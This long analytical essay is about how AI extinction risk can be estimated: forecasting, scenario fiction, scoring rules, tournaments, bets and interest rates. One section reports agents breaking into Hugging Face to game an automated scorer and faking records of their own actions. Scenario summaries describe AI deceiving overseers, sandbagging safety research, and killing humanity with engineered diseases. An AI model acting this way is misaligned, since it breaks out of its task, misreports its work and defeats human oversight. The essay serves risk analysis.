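A forecaster's good track record might make up for the lack of an explanation, but not when the event is very rare. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who are equally good except that one never gives a probability below 1%. Under one common scoring method, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably which was better. So even a forecaster with an excellent record could be greatly overstating small risks.

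They add that people can interpret the same number in opposite ways. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%, whereas they would use that word only for someone whose figure was about a thousand times lower.

Estimates made since then have much the same weakness. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). A month later the former Google DeepMind scientist Alex Turner put the chance of extinction or a catastrophic derailment of civilisation at about one in three. NDTV Profit's *Sounding the Alarm* (2026) reports that he called this an intuitive assessment, not the output of a model. Vermeer, who proposed RAND's extinction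 study, says in the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) that such figures are better understood as "prophecies", because each depends on assumptions that nobody can test.

The usual reply is that governments can't avoid estimating these probabilities, because doing nothing is also a decision. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares their position to that of the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The engineers had no large statistical trials, but somebody still had to decide whether to launch.

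A simple calculation shows how a decision implies a probability. Suppose a government values eight billion lives at $1 million each, or $8 quadrillion in total, and is considering a measure that would halve the risk of extinction. The measure is worth its cost if:

risk of extinction > cost ÷ (0.5 × $8 quadrillion)

If the measure costs $10 billion, the threshold is 1 in 400,000. A government that thinks the measure would work but refuses to pay for it is acting as if the risk were lower than that. If the measure costs $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's economic output, the threshold is 2.5%.

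The reply works well for the cheap measure. Freitas-Groff's lowest figure is 40 times the threshold, so a government could justify paying with only a rough estimate of the risk. But 2.5% is in the middle of his range, so people who disagree about which past cases to count would make opposite decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is therefore strongest against the most drastic policies, such as stopping AI development, the ones they most want to resist. The assumption that the measure would halve the risk is also a guess, and Narayanan and Kapoor think restricting AI development would probably increase the danger.

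Aryeh Englander, commenting on the essay at AI Snake Oil, asked how Narayanan and Kapoor could be confident that restrictions would raise the risk if nobody can estimate it. They recommend policies that would do some good even if the risk is negligible. Englander accepts this but says the policies should also do some good if the risk is high, and he is right that their test doesn't cover that case. They would answer that whoever wants to restrict people's freedom has to make the case for it, but that is a principle about government and doesn't reduce the risk.

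In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), Molly Hickman of the forecasting site Metaculus gives another reason for using probabilities. They make it possible to track who is usually right about AI progress. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour forecasts of progress, as long as the questions are clear, because the answers arrive soon enough to check. The remaining disagreement is about whether skill at those questions carries over to predicting extinction, which checking the forecasts cannot settle.

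### What the attack on Hugging Face is evidence for

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote before the most serious known case of AI agents acting outside their instructions. In July 2026, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing their ability to hack software. METR published an account of the incident by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

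OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had been given impossible tasks. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. Their reasoning described the attack as unethical and outside their task, but they went ahead, partly to help the other agents. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked records of an agent's actions, though all the fakes investigators found were small.

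The Hugging Face attack is strong evidence that present-day agents can exceed their authority in large numbers without any person directing them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the attack a "warning shot" and draws much the same conclusion, but notes that it happened without proper safeguards. The company's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* adds that the agents lacked the protections OpenAI puts on its products, and that the main model was a prototype the company never intended to release. The attack is therefore much weaker evidence about how often publicly available products would do the same.

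Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, thinks the story about rogue machines is a distraction. In the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, she says that basic engineering practices would have prevented the attack, and that it suits OpenAI to credit its models with autonomy or intent that they don't have. She may well be right about the engineering, but better security wouldn't explain why the agents tried to get out. Whether they had intentions in any deep sense matters little here, because the break-in happened either way.

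How much the attack should change someone's estimate depends on what they expected. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* observes that AI systems had been cheating on tests for years and had recently become excellent hackers, so the combination was not very surprising, although the post still counts it as a misaligned AI going rogue. The attack should change the estimate a lot for anyone who thought agents would stay within their assigned task, but only a little for those who already believed both facts.

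None of this provides much evidence about extinction. RAND's team listed four things that an AI would need to kill everyone, and the attack is evidence about only one of them, the ability to deceive people for long enough. That evidence is indirect, because the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer. They showed no goal of causing extinction, no control over weapons or factories, and no ability to run without human maintainers. Broad and Metz point out in *AI could possibly end humanity* (2026) that when an AI system goes rogue today, its developer can shut it off.

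We can estimate the effects of a large asteroid from small ones because both obey the same physics. The attack is a weaker guide to an AI catastrophe, because an agent would need new abilities and probably different goals to get from cheating on a test to taking over the world.

In the formula for combining probabilities, the attack is evidence about the chance of takeover. Suppose someone doubles that chance from 5% to 10% because of it. If they accept Greenblatt's 25% chance of extinction given takeover, their estimate of extinction through takeover rises from 1.25% to 2.5%. The attack should hardly change the 25%. The agents put cheating ahead of what they recognised as right, which slightly weakens the hope that training will leave AI with some respect for people. But breaking into a company's servers is much less serious than killing anyone, and Wijk and his colleagues did not examine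 whether the agents would have done anything worse. It is no clearer than it was before July 2026 whether machines could keep themselves running or survivors could rebuild.

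## What detailed scenarios can and cannot show

Because there are no past cases to count and no tested theory, some researchers describe an AI catastrophe as a story, with dates, companies and a sequence of decisions. A story is easier to picture than a probability, but it can also seem more likely than it is. Added details can make it more convincing, even though each one is another thing that could turn out wrong.

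### Why detail persuades

Two events together can never be more probable than either one of them. For example, an invasion that leads to a break in diplomatic relations cannot be more probable than the break, because the break could also happen without an invasion. Someone who judges the combination to be more probable than the break commits the *conjunction fallacy*.

In a 1983 paper, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman tested whether professionals make this mistake. In July 1982 they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance that Russia would invade Poland and that relations would be completely suspended, both in 1983. Both groups used a nine-point scale from less than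 0.01% to 50% or more. The table gives the geometric means of their estimates, with two similar comparisons.

| Outcome in 1983 | Who answered | Outcome alone | With a cause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet break | Forecasters | 0.14% | 0.47% (invasion of Poland) |
| 30% drop in US oil consumption | Forecasters | 0.22% | 0.36% (sharp price rise) |
| North American flood that drowns over 1,000 | Students | 2.2% | 3.1% (Californian earthquake) |

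The invasion made the forecasters' typical estimate more than three times as high, though it could only have lowered the true probability.

No forecaster contradicted himself, because each saw only one version. Those who gave low figures may not have thought of Poland, in which case mentioning the invasion was a useful reminder. But another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. They asked students whether a man picked at random from a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. The students saw both options, and 58% wrongly chose the second. When the age was that of a different man, so that it no longer helped to explain the heart attack, only 29% of another group made the same mistake.

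Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people naturally judge how likely the effect would be if the cause had happened, and that this higher number raises their estimate of the chance of both happening. Someone who reads that an AI makes a virus and kills everyone might likewise think about how deadly the virus would be and forget to ask how likely the AI is to make one.

### Multiplying the steps

Suppose a scenario has eight independent details, each 80% likely. The chance that all eight are right is:

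0.8⁸ = 0.17, or 17%

A scenario is more likely to be true when its details support one another. If the first detail is 80% likely, and each of the other seven is 95% likely given those before it, the chance that all eight are true is 56%. In *Burdensome Details*, Yudkowsky warns that people may accept a large bundle of unsupported claims about the future because a few central ones sound strong.

But 17% is the probability of that exact story, and many different stories can end the same way. A 95-year-old man has only a tiny chance of falling in March, breaking a hip and dying of pneumonia in April. Any other death described in that much detail is also very unlikely, yet he will almost certainly die within twenty years. Similarly, if extinction could happen in many ways, its total probability could be high even if each way is improbable.

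Dividing an event into invented stages and multiplying their probabilities can make almost anything look unlikely. A commuter needs her alarm to ring, her car to start, the road to be open and so on. If there are ten such conditions and each holds on 95% of days, multiplying the probabilities gives about a 60% chance that she gets to work. But she gets there nearly every day, because when the car won't start she takes the bus. A critic who divides the path to an AI catastrophe into twenty stages and gives each one a probability of 80% will arrive at about 1%, whatever the real risk.

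Multiplying the probabilities of a scenario's stages gives the probability of the whole only if every stage is necessary and each probability assumes that the earlier stages have happened. RAND's four requirements for extinction nearly meet the first condition, since Vermeer's team thought an attempt would fail if any one were missing. Ignoring the second condition can make the estimate much too low. For example, if each requirement has an invented 30% chance and they are independent, the chance of all four is 0.8%. If meeting the earlier requirements raises the chance of each later one to 70%, the chance of all four is 10%. The requirements are probably connected to some degree, because an AI that could run without human maintainers would already control a lot of machinery.

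Tversky and Kahneman found a related bias. When two outcomes are equally probable, people tend to overrate the one that requires a series of likely steps, such as a careful plan succeeding, compared with the one that could happen in many unlikely ways, such as the plan failing. This could make developers too confident in their safety measures, and pessimists too confident that an AI's plan to kill everyone would work.

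### Predicting a more capable agent

A writer who invents a superintelligence has to decide what it does without being as clever as it is. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* illustrates the difficulty with Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making the same moves.

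This idea, associated with the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, still lets us predict some things. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky writes that he would guess the same next move for Kasparov as for a lesser grandmaster, but he can still expect Kasparov to win. According to Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, with any sufficiently intelligent program we likewise become less sure of its exact actions and more sure of the final result.

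A reader quoted in *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence* objected that coins behave this way too, since nobody can predict a single toss but about half of a large number will be heads. That is true, but we expect half heads because nothing steers the coins, whereas we expect Kasparov to win because he steers the game and we know what he wants from it. Deep Blue's programmers likewise knew what outcome their machine was steering toward.

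Someone who is sure that Kasparov will win a chess game still can't say which pieces will be left on the board. The comparison with chess supports the claim that a far more capable AI system would win a conflict with people, but what the world would look like afterwards depends on the system's goals, which nobody knows.

Some features of that world are easier to guess than others. Machines that had won would probably have reliable power stations, because almost any goal requires electricity. Whether they would also keep people alive depends on the machines' weak preferences, about which Greenblatt disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares.

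The comparison doesn't help with a system that is strange but not especially capable. Such a system might search for plans where people wouldn't think to look, and so be hard to predict even if it was worse than people overall. It could kill a great many people and then fail in a way that neither it nor anyone else had predicted.

### Why films have survivors

Many people's ideas about an AI catastrophe come from fiction. A film needs characters to follow and a fight that either side might win. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom called the resulting distortion "good-story bias". If films and novels shape our sense of what is realistic, we will overestimate the probability of futures that make good stories. He asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct, with no warning and no successor. That scenario might be more probable than one in which human heroes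 defeat an army of robots, but it would be less entertaining.

In both *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*, some people survive and the machines still work. It would be hard to make a film about a world with no survivors and no working machines. Nonfiction can omit this outcome too. None of the twelve scenarios that Conn summarises from Tegmark's book has an AI kill everyone and then break down.

Yudkowsky goes further in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. He argues that even the most careful novelist isn't making a forecast, because a story has to follow a single line, while a forecaster can say "I don't know". In his example, a novelist can't give the hero a weapon that is a titanium sword with 30% probability, a crowbar with 20% and a black discus with 45%, and has to choose one.

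Yudkowsky's other complaint is that people treat fiction as if it were history. Viewers of *The Terminator* didn't hide in fallout shelters on the date of its nuclear war, but they still mention the war as if it had happened on another planet. Yudkowsky caught himself making the same mistake. When someone cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel as evidence about brain implants, he began to protest that the character had lost most of his hardware, before remembering that the character was fictional.

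Films also affect which possibilities people consider first. Yudkowsky measures the problem in bits of evidence, each of which doubles the odds of a hypothesis. If a world like that of *The Matrix* starts with odds of 1 to 2¹⁰⁰, it takes 98 bits to raise them to 1 to 4, and six more to raise them to 16 to 1. Nearly all the evidence is needed just to make that world worth taking seriously, and anyone who begins by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* has skipped the search for that evidence.

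Bostrom's remedy for good-story bias is to give more probability to boring futures and less to dramatic ones. He doesn't say how much more, and he describes the research on how people misjudge risks as ambiguous. It is also unclear which futures count as boring. Sudden extinction could be one, and *Governing Boring Apocalypses* describes another, in which social, cultural and natural processes combine to cause a catastrophe, though many of them would hardly seem worth worrying about separately. A future in which nothing terrible happens would be even more boring. Good-story bias is therefore a reason to distrust the feeling that an ending is far-fetched, but we can't use it to work out which ending to expect.

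### Three scenario works

*AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, describes the next few years month by month, with the stated goal of "predictive accuracy". It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. In the story, a fictional company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up AI research. By September 2027 it has Agent-4, a system that is better at that research than any human and has goals of its own. The story then splits into a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending in which humans remain in control.

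In the race ending, Agent-4 builds a successor loyal to it. The successor gains the trust of the US government and makes a secret deal with the rival Chinese AI. Human workers with augmented-reality glasses help the machines build factories, which by the end of 2028 are making a million robots a month. In mid-2030 the AI releases a dozen diseases that spread silently, then triggers them with a chemical spray. Drones kill the survivors in bunkers and submarines. By 2035, laboratories and data centres cover the Earth, and creatures bred from humans sit in offices and approve of everything they see.

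Memorable details like the office creatures make a story less probable. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that he and his colleagues wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail, and that a specific hypothesis can be worth stating even if it is unlikely. They call their own task impossible, and compare predicting Agent-4's strategy with predicting the moves of a much better chess player. They are also very uncertain about what goals such an AI would have, and gave it almost no concern for human preferences to keep the story concrete. The deaths in 2030 follow largely from that choice, so the story can't show whether a real AI would spare people.

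*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also contains a story, about an AI called Sable that escapes from its developer. Sable spreads a virus that causes cancer, and people come to rely more and more on AI and robots. Yudkowsky and Soares offer this as one illustration of how humanity might lose, and claim to know the outcome but not how it would come about. Their case that everyone would die depends on a separate argument about what an AI would want, so the story adds little support to it, and a mistake in the story would do it little damage.

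Critch and Tsimerman wrote *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) to answer people who hear that AI could kill everyone and ask "But how?" They define omnicide as the killing of all or almost all humans, sort it into five categories by who, if anyone, intends to kill, and write one story for each category.

| Who intends to kill | What happens | People at the end of the story |
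|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Robots gain legal rights and outcompete people, and solar panels replace farmland | Most of those remaining die of hunger or other side effects |
| States | Automated border defences escalate into a world war | Almost all are dead |
| Institutions | A robotics company at war with governments releases a disease and keeps the vaccine | Most are dead |
| Individuals | Terrorists rehearse an attack in a simulated world, then carry it out | Most or all are dead |
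| AI | Two AI systems win a war with human allies, then build an economy that needs no people | The AI systems begin using them as raw material |

The categories cover every possible omnicide, and they don't overlap if each case goes into the first one that fits. Their probabilities can therefore be added, which avoids judging a whole class of futures by one story. If each category had a 1% chance, the total would be 5%, even if the story in each had only a one-in-a-million chance. Critch and Tsimerman don't estimate these probabilities, and their list would be complete even if all five were close to zero.

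As the right-hand column shows, the taxonomy covers little of what comes next. Most of the stories stop while some people could still be alive. In the story about the robotics company, the survivors might include vaccinated employees who have a fleet of robots that can make more robots. Those employees would have far better prospects than a scattered band of farmers. Critch and Tsimerman also leave out extinction through falling birth rates, which Tegmark thought might end even a peaceful coexistence.

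### How *AI 2027* has done so far

Kokotajlo had written an earlier scenario in 2021, about the five years to 2026. Its accuracy impressed many readers, though Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of his later co-authors, notes that some events came years sooner than he had predicted. For example, he expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in 2024, but it did so in 2022.

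In early 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the 2025 predictions in its scenario *AI 2027*. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) reports that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace and that most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule.

| Prediction | In *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
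| Leading company's yearly revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead over other US companies | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The 65% depends partly on how the graders combined the results. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, but seven of the fifteen are about computing power, so the graders averaged by category instead. If the 65% pace continued, the story's progression from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 rather than within 2027. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the graders put it between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

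This is a more serious test than most forecasters set themselves, even though the team graded its own work. But it doesn't test the aftermath. Everything the team graded comes before October 2027, when the story splits into one ending where everyone dies and another where humans remain in control. A perfect score for 2025 would have shown that the team was good at extrapolating trends in computing power and revenue, but it wouldn't have made either ending more likely than the other.

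The claims that matter most to the scenario's ending are also the hardest to grade. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* pointed out that nobody can grade the claim "the model was aligned" until something goes seriously wrong, whereas benchmark scores come out within months.

### What scenarios are good for

Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible, or help set limits on its probability. A single story can set a lower limit, because an outcome is at least as likely as any one route to it. For instance, someone who gives the race ending of *AI 2027* a 0.1% chance can't consistently give extinction a lower one.

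A good scenario can also refute a claim that something is impossible, such as the hypothesis that RAND's team tested. In the race ending, the AI meets all four of RAND's requirements in a workable order. It deceives people, gains control of weapons and factories, and has robots to maintain it before it kills anyone. The biology is much less complete, with no explanation of how a dozen diseases could infect almost everyone unnoticed and then lie dormant until a chemical signal, so a biologist would have to judge whether such weapons could exist.

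Gaps like this are easier to find once somebody has written the steps down. In Critch and Tsimerman's story about terrorists, rehearsals in a simulated world remove every point at which the attack might fail. That would work only if the simulation matched the real world, down to the most remote villages. AI Impacts found a similar gap when it asked who would run the power stations after everyone fell over dead. More scenario writers could catch such mistakes by continuing past the last human death. A writer who followed the machines for another fifty years would have to explain how they replaced their pumps and processors.

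Scenarios can also suggest what to watch for. In both *AI 2027* and Critch and Tsimerman's story about AI, the machines first build an economy that can run without people, then kill the remaining humans. If that order is right, tracking how many people the production chain still needs, as Cotra proposes, would give some warning.

Other apparent signs are much weaker evidence. In the race ending, AI cures most diseases and ends poverty, and people trust it more with each week that passes without treachery. A friendly AI would produce the same calm, so people can't use it to rule out a hostile AI that is waiting. OpenBrain does find a better sign. Adding random noise to Agent-4 makes it better at some safety research, which suggests that it has been holding back. In the race ending, the committee in charge decides that the evidence is inconclusive and votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

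## Forecasts that no one would be left to check

*AI 2027* made predictions for 2025 that its team could grade, because people were there to compare them with events. No human could ever confirm a prediction that AI will kill everyone by 2100, although anyone alive in 2100 could see that it had failed. Some philosophers would doubt that such a claim means anything. For forecasters, the more practical problem is that nobody could reward them for being right.

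### Whether such claims mean anything

The philosophical doubt comes from *verificationism*, the view that a factual statement has meaning only if some observation could count for or against it. A. J. Ayer, who made the view famous in English in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), required only that the observation be possible in principle. His example was the claim that mountains exist on the far side of the Moon. Nobody in 1936 could go and look, but people knew what looking would involve. A claim about an Earth without people passes this test because a visitor from elsewhere could find the cities empty.

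A universe with no observers is a harder case, since nobody could observe it even in principle. But "somebody will be alive in 2100" is clearly meaningful, and people can check it. Its denial must be meaningful too, because negating a meaningful sentence doesn't make it meaningless.

The French philosopher Quentin Meillassoux gives a more general reply in *After Finitude* (2006). Scientists say that the Earth formed about 4.5 billion years ago, long before anything could think about it. Meillassoux argues that this claim, as scientists mean it, is true only if it is true of a world without minds. He extends the point to claims about events after human extinction, when nobody would be thinking about the world either.

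The early Earth left evidence in old rocks, but the future has left no traces, so claims about the aftermath are harder to support. They can still be meaningful. Astronomers, for example, can predict that the Sun will grow brighter whether or not anyone is there to see it.

In *No Apocalypse, Not Now*, a 1984 lecture on nuclear war, Jacques Derrida called such a war "fabulously textual" because it had never happened and existed only in what people said and wrote about it. (He thought the bombs of 1945 had ended a conventional war, not started a nuclear one.) He did not conclude that the danger was imaginary, and the talk had real effects, since governments built arsenals and planned strategies around it. An AI catastrophe also exists so far only in papers, stories and forecasts, and these already influence what companies and governments do. Derrida's point explains where our ideas about the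 event come from, but how people write about it doesn't determine whether anyone would survive it.

Even if no human survived to check a forecast, evidence of what happened might remain. Machines that outlived people might keep records, and a later species might find chemical signs of industry in the rock. If every trace disappeared, the forecast would still be right or wrong, just as it either rained or didn't rain on a particular hill on a particular morning 70 million years ago, even though nobody will ever know which.

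### Why honest forecasts would lose

Suppose a forecaster believes that extinction has probability *p* and reports *r*. A common method, the Brier score, penalises her by the squared difference between her report and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If somebody always works out the score, her expected penalty is:

*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*²

This is smallest when *r* = *p*, so she does best by reporting what she believes. But nobody would work out her score after human extinction. The first term disappears, leaving:

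(1 − *p*)*r*²

This is smallest when *r* = 0, whatever she believes. The table shows her expected penalty if she thinks the chance of extinction is 20%.

| Her report | If somebody always scores her | If only survivors can score her |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.20 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.20 |

A forecaster who was 99% sure of extinction would still get her best score by reporting zero, because her forecast can be scored only if people survive. For the same reason, whenever people are alive to compare forecasters, those who said zero will have the best track records.

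The problem is milder, though still serious, for disasters that leave survivors. After a collapse, people might be too busy looking for food to settle old forecasts. If there is a probability *s* that someone would still keep score, the best report is:

*r* = *ps* ÷ (*ps* + 1 − *p*)

With *p* at 20% and *s* at 50%, she should report 11%. If *s* is only 10%, she should report 2.4%.

Many forecasters would tell the truth anyway because they care about it. But the score gives them no reason to, and no one else can use it to decide which forecasters to trust.

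### Paying forecasters to predict one another

*Reciprocal scoring* avoids waiting for the event. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, describe how it works:

1. Organisers recruit people who have done well on questions with known answers.
2. They divide these people into two groups that don't communicate.
3. Each person predicts the median forecast of the other group.
4. The organisers pay more for predictions that are closer to that median.

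The organisers can pay forecasters as soon as the forecasts are in, even if the question is about 2100. The method relies on forecasters converging on accurate answers. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if everyone expects everyone else to aim for the truth, each of them should predict the most accurate answer.

Forecasters rewarded for matching each other could agree on a careless answer. Karger and his colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie predicting how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and winning only if they all give the same number. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work. If each expects the others to give one of these answers, none of them gains by giving a different one. But if Bob and Charlie know that one of the three always does the serious work, and everyone who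 does it reaches the same answer, then 500 million is the only stable result.

That last assumption is doubtful for AI. Well-informed people have read the same arguments about extinction and reached estimates that differ a thousandfold. A forecaster with an unusual insight would also have reason to leave it out of her forecast if she thought the other group had missed it. Karger and colleagues reply that large groups miss little. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding some piece of information, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This argument works for an obscure article that anyone might find, but less well for a judgement that most people would reject even after hearing it.

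The team tested the method on questions they could check. In June 2021 they asked 1,284 people to forecast things such as the weather, oil prices and COVID-19 cases at the end of that month. They offered one group prizes for coming closest to the truth, and another group prizes for coming closest to the forecasts of a panel of *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. A third group got prizes at random. On the main measure of accuracy, the first two groups did equally well, and both beat the third. On a second measure, the group scored against the superforecasters did slightly worse than the group scored against the truth.

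A second experiment shows the weakness. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen excellent forecasters each estimated how 13 policies would affect American deaths from COVID-19. The teams did not communicate, but they ranked the policies in nearly the same order (a correlation of 0.83). Their combined median forecast was 280,000 deaths in 2020, and the real number was almost 379,000. Other forecasts at the time were similar, so the teams could have predicted each other well and still shared the mistake. In a survey afterwards, 7 of 19 forecasters said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief.

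Reciprocal scoring rewards two groups of forecasters for agreeing with each other. Their agreement is a good guide to the truth only if they have some other way of finding it. They do for next month's weather, but on human extinction both groups could be wrong in the same way, and nobody would discover it from their scores.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest attempt to use such methods on extinction ran from June to October 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part. They went through four stages of forecasting and discussion, with rewards for accuracy and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. They also predicted one another's answers. These were the final medians for AI:

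| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of people within five years | 2.1% | 12% |
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |

The organisers counted a fall below 5,000 people as extinction, so these figures allow for a few survivors.

The experts' figure for extinction is about eight times the superforecasters'. But dividing each group's figure for extinction by its figure for catastrophe gives about 18% for the superforecasters and 25% for the experts. The comparison is rough because the ratio of two medians isn't necessarily the median of the individual forecasters' ratios. Still, it suggests that the two groups disagreed much more about whether a catastrophe would happen than about whether it would kill nearly everyone.

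Months of debate barely reduced the gap. This may be because people look for evidence that confirms their views when they don't expect anyone to check their answers. The participants most worried about AI overestimated how worried other people would be, which is good evidence of a bias. They also made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. This is weaker evidence, because someone who thinks AI will become dangerous in 2050 has no reason to make unusual forecasts about 2024.

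By mid-2025 the organisers knew the answers to 38 of the 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts had done equally well overall, so their records give little reason to favour either 0.38% or 3%. Both groups had underestimated some of the progress in AI. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, to AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it reached that standard in July 2025. These underestimates are a reason to expect powerful AI sooner than either group did, but they don't show what such AI would do to people.

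### Betting on the end of the world

A bet on doom can work if the optimist pays first. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan (2017) gave Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky has to return $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI that does not share human goals has ended the world before 1 January 2030.

The bet's terms avoid the ambiguity of "doom". Caplan wins if any biological humans are still on the surface of the Earth. He would win if AI kept people in a zoo, or if a million starving survivors remained after a collapse, although in those cases he might find it hard to collect his winnings. He would also win if somebody deliberately used an AI under their control to end the world.

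The bet is worth taking for Yudkowsky only if he thinks doom is likely enough. Suppose he values money as if it earned 2% a year above inflation. The $100 is then worth 100 × 1.02¹³, or $129, by 2030, so he breaks even when:

200 × (1 − *p*) = 129, which gives *p* = 35%

The answer depends heavily on the interest rate.

| Real interest rate | Break-even chance of doom |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% |
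| 4% | 17% |
| 5.5% | About zero |

Caplan describes it as mainly a bet that real interest rates will stay below 5.5%. The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how it differed from any other loan, since nobody would repay a mortgage after the end of the world either. If Yudkowsky could borrow $100 from a bank at 2%, he would owe $129 in 2030 instead of $200, so the loan would be better for him however pessimistic he was. The 35% threshold therefore applies only to someone who can't borrow more cheaply elsewhere.

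The bet also does not reveal what Yudkowsky believed, since he said it did not necessarily reflect a strong view about the date. He explained that he had just lost two large bets while Caplan kept winning, so he wanted Caplan's luck on the side of survival.

*Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) describes a bet with terms less generous to the pessimist. Caplan paid Greg Colbourn $250, and Colbourn will owe him $500, adjusted for inflation, if people are still here at the start of 2030. Repaying double after four years is like borrowing at 19% interest a year, and at a real interest rate of 2%, the bet breaks even if the chance of doom is about 46%. Many people can borrow at a lower rate, so accepting these terms is better evidence of real pessimism.

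Colbourn has also taken a €10,000 bet that runs to the end of 2027. According to *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, he thought AGI was at most five years away and had about a 90% chance of leading to doom. The other party put the risk of extinction at one in ten million a year. But someone who put it at 5% a year might have taken the same side, so we can't use the bet to tell which of these two estimates is right.

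Caplan adds that he has never met a pessimist who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the last few years. This is a fair challenge to anyone who is nearly certain that the end is close. It is much weaker against someone who puts the chance of doom by 2040 at 20%, because that person has an 80% chance of having to repay the money. People who are trying to prevent a disaster may also care more about their work than about enjoying the time left.

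Ordinary prediction markets have the same problem as the Brier score. A share that pays $1 if humanity dies out is worth nothing to its owner, so its price should be close to zero whatever traders believe. In Manifold Markets' *If most of the economy becomes automated without us all dying*, traders bet on whether Yudkowsky would then admit he was wrong. The question is void if every human dies within 24 months of the automation.

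### What interest rates can tell us

Bond markets might contain information about doom even though nobody trades on it directly. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that people save less if they expect to be dead. They also save less if they expect to be much richer. Either way, borrowers have to offer more interest to attract savings. A simple model gives the real interest rate as:

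real rate = impatience + *γ* × growth + yearly risk of extinction

Here *γ* measures how quickly extra spending loses its value as people get richer. If impatience and growth are each 1% and *γ* is 1, the rate is 2%. Growth of 30% a year, the paper's benchmark for transformative AI, would raise the rate to 31%. With growth still at 1%, a 3% yearly risk of extinction would raise it to 5%.

In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin says the 30-year real interest rate in the United States was about 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but within the historical range. He concludes that markets don't expect an economic explosion soon, though he says the method couldn't easily detect a rise in growth to only 5%.

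A moderate risk of extinction would be hard to detect from interest rates. A 20% chance of extinction over 30 years is about 0.74% a year, which in this model adds less than one percentage point to the rate. A 3% chance by 2100, the tournament experts' figure, adds about 0.04 points. Ordinary rates are therefore evidence against near-certain extinction within a few years, but not against most published estimates. Even a very high rate wouldn't show whether investors expected to become rich or to die.

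Other economists doubt that the rate would rise. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a paper by Caleb Maresca, who models an economy in which people benefit unequally from AI. In his main example, growth rises from 2% to 11% and the interest rate on safe assets falls to near zero. People who lose their wages to automation might save more. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" can take different forms. If growth brought new goods that money can't buy today, for example, people might want to save for them.

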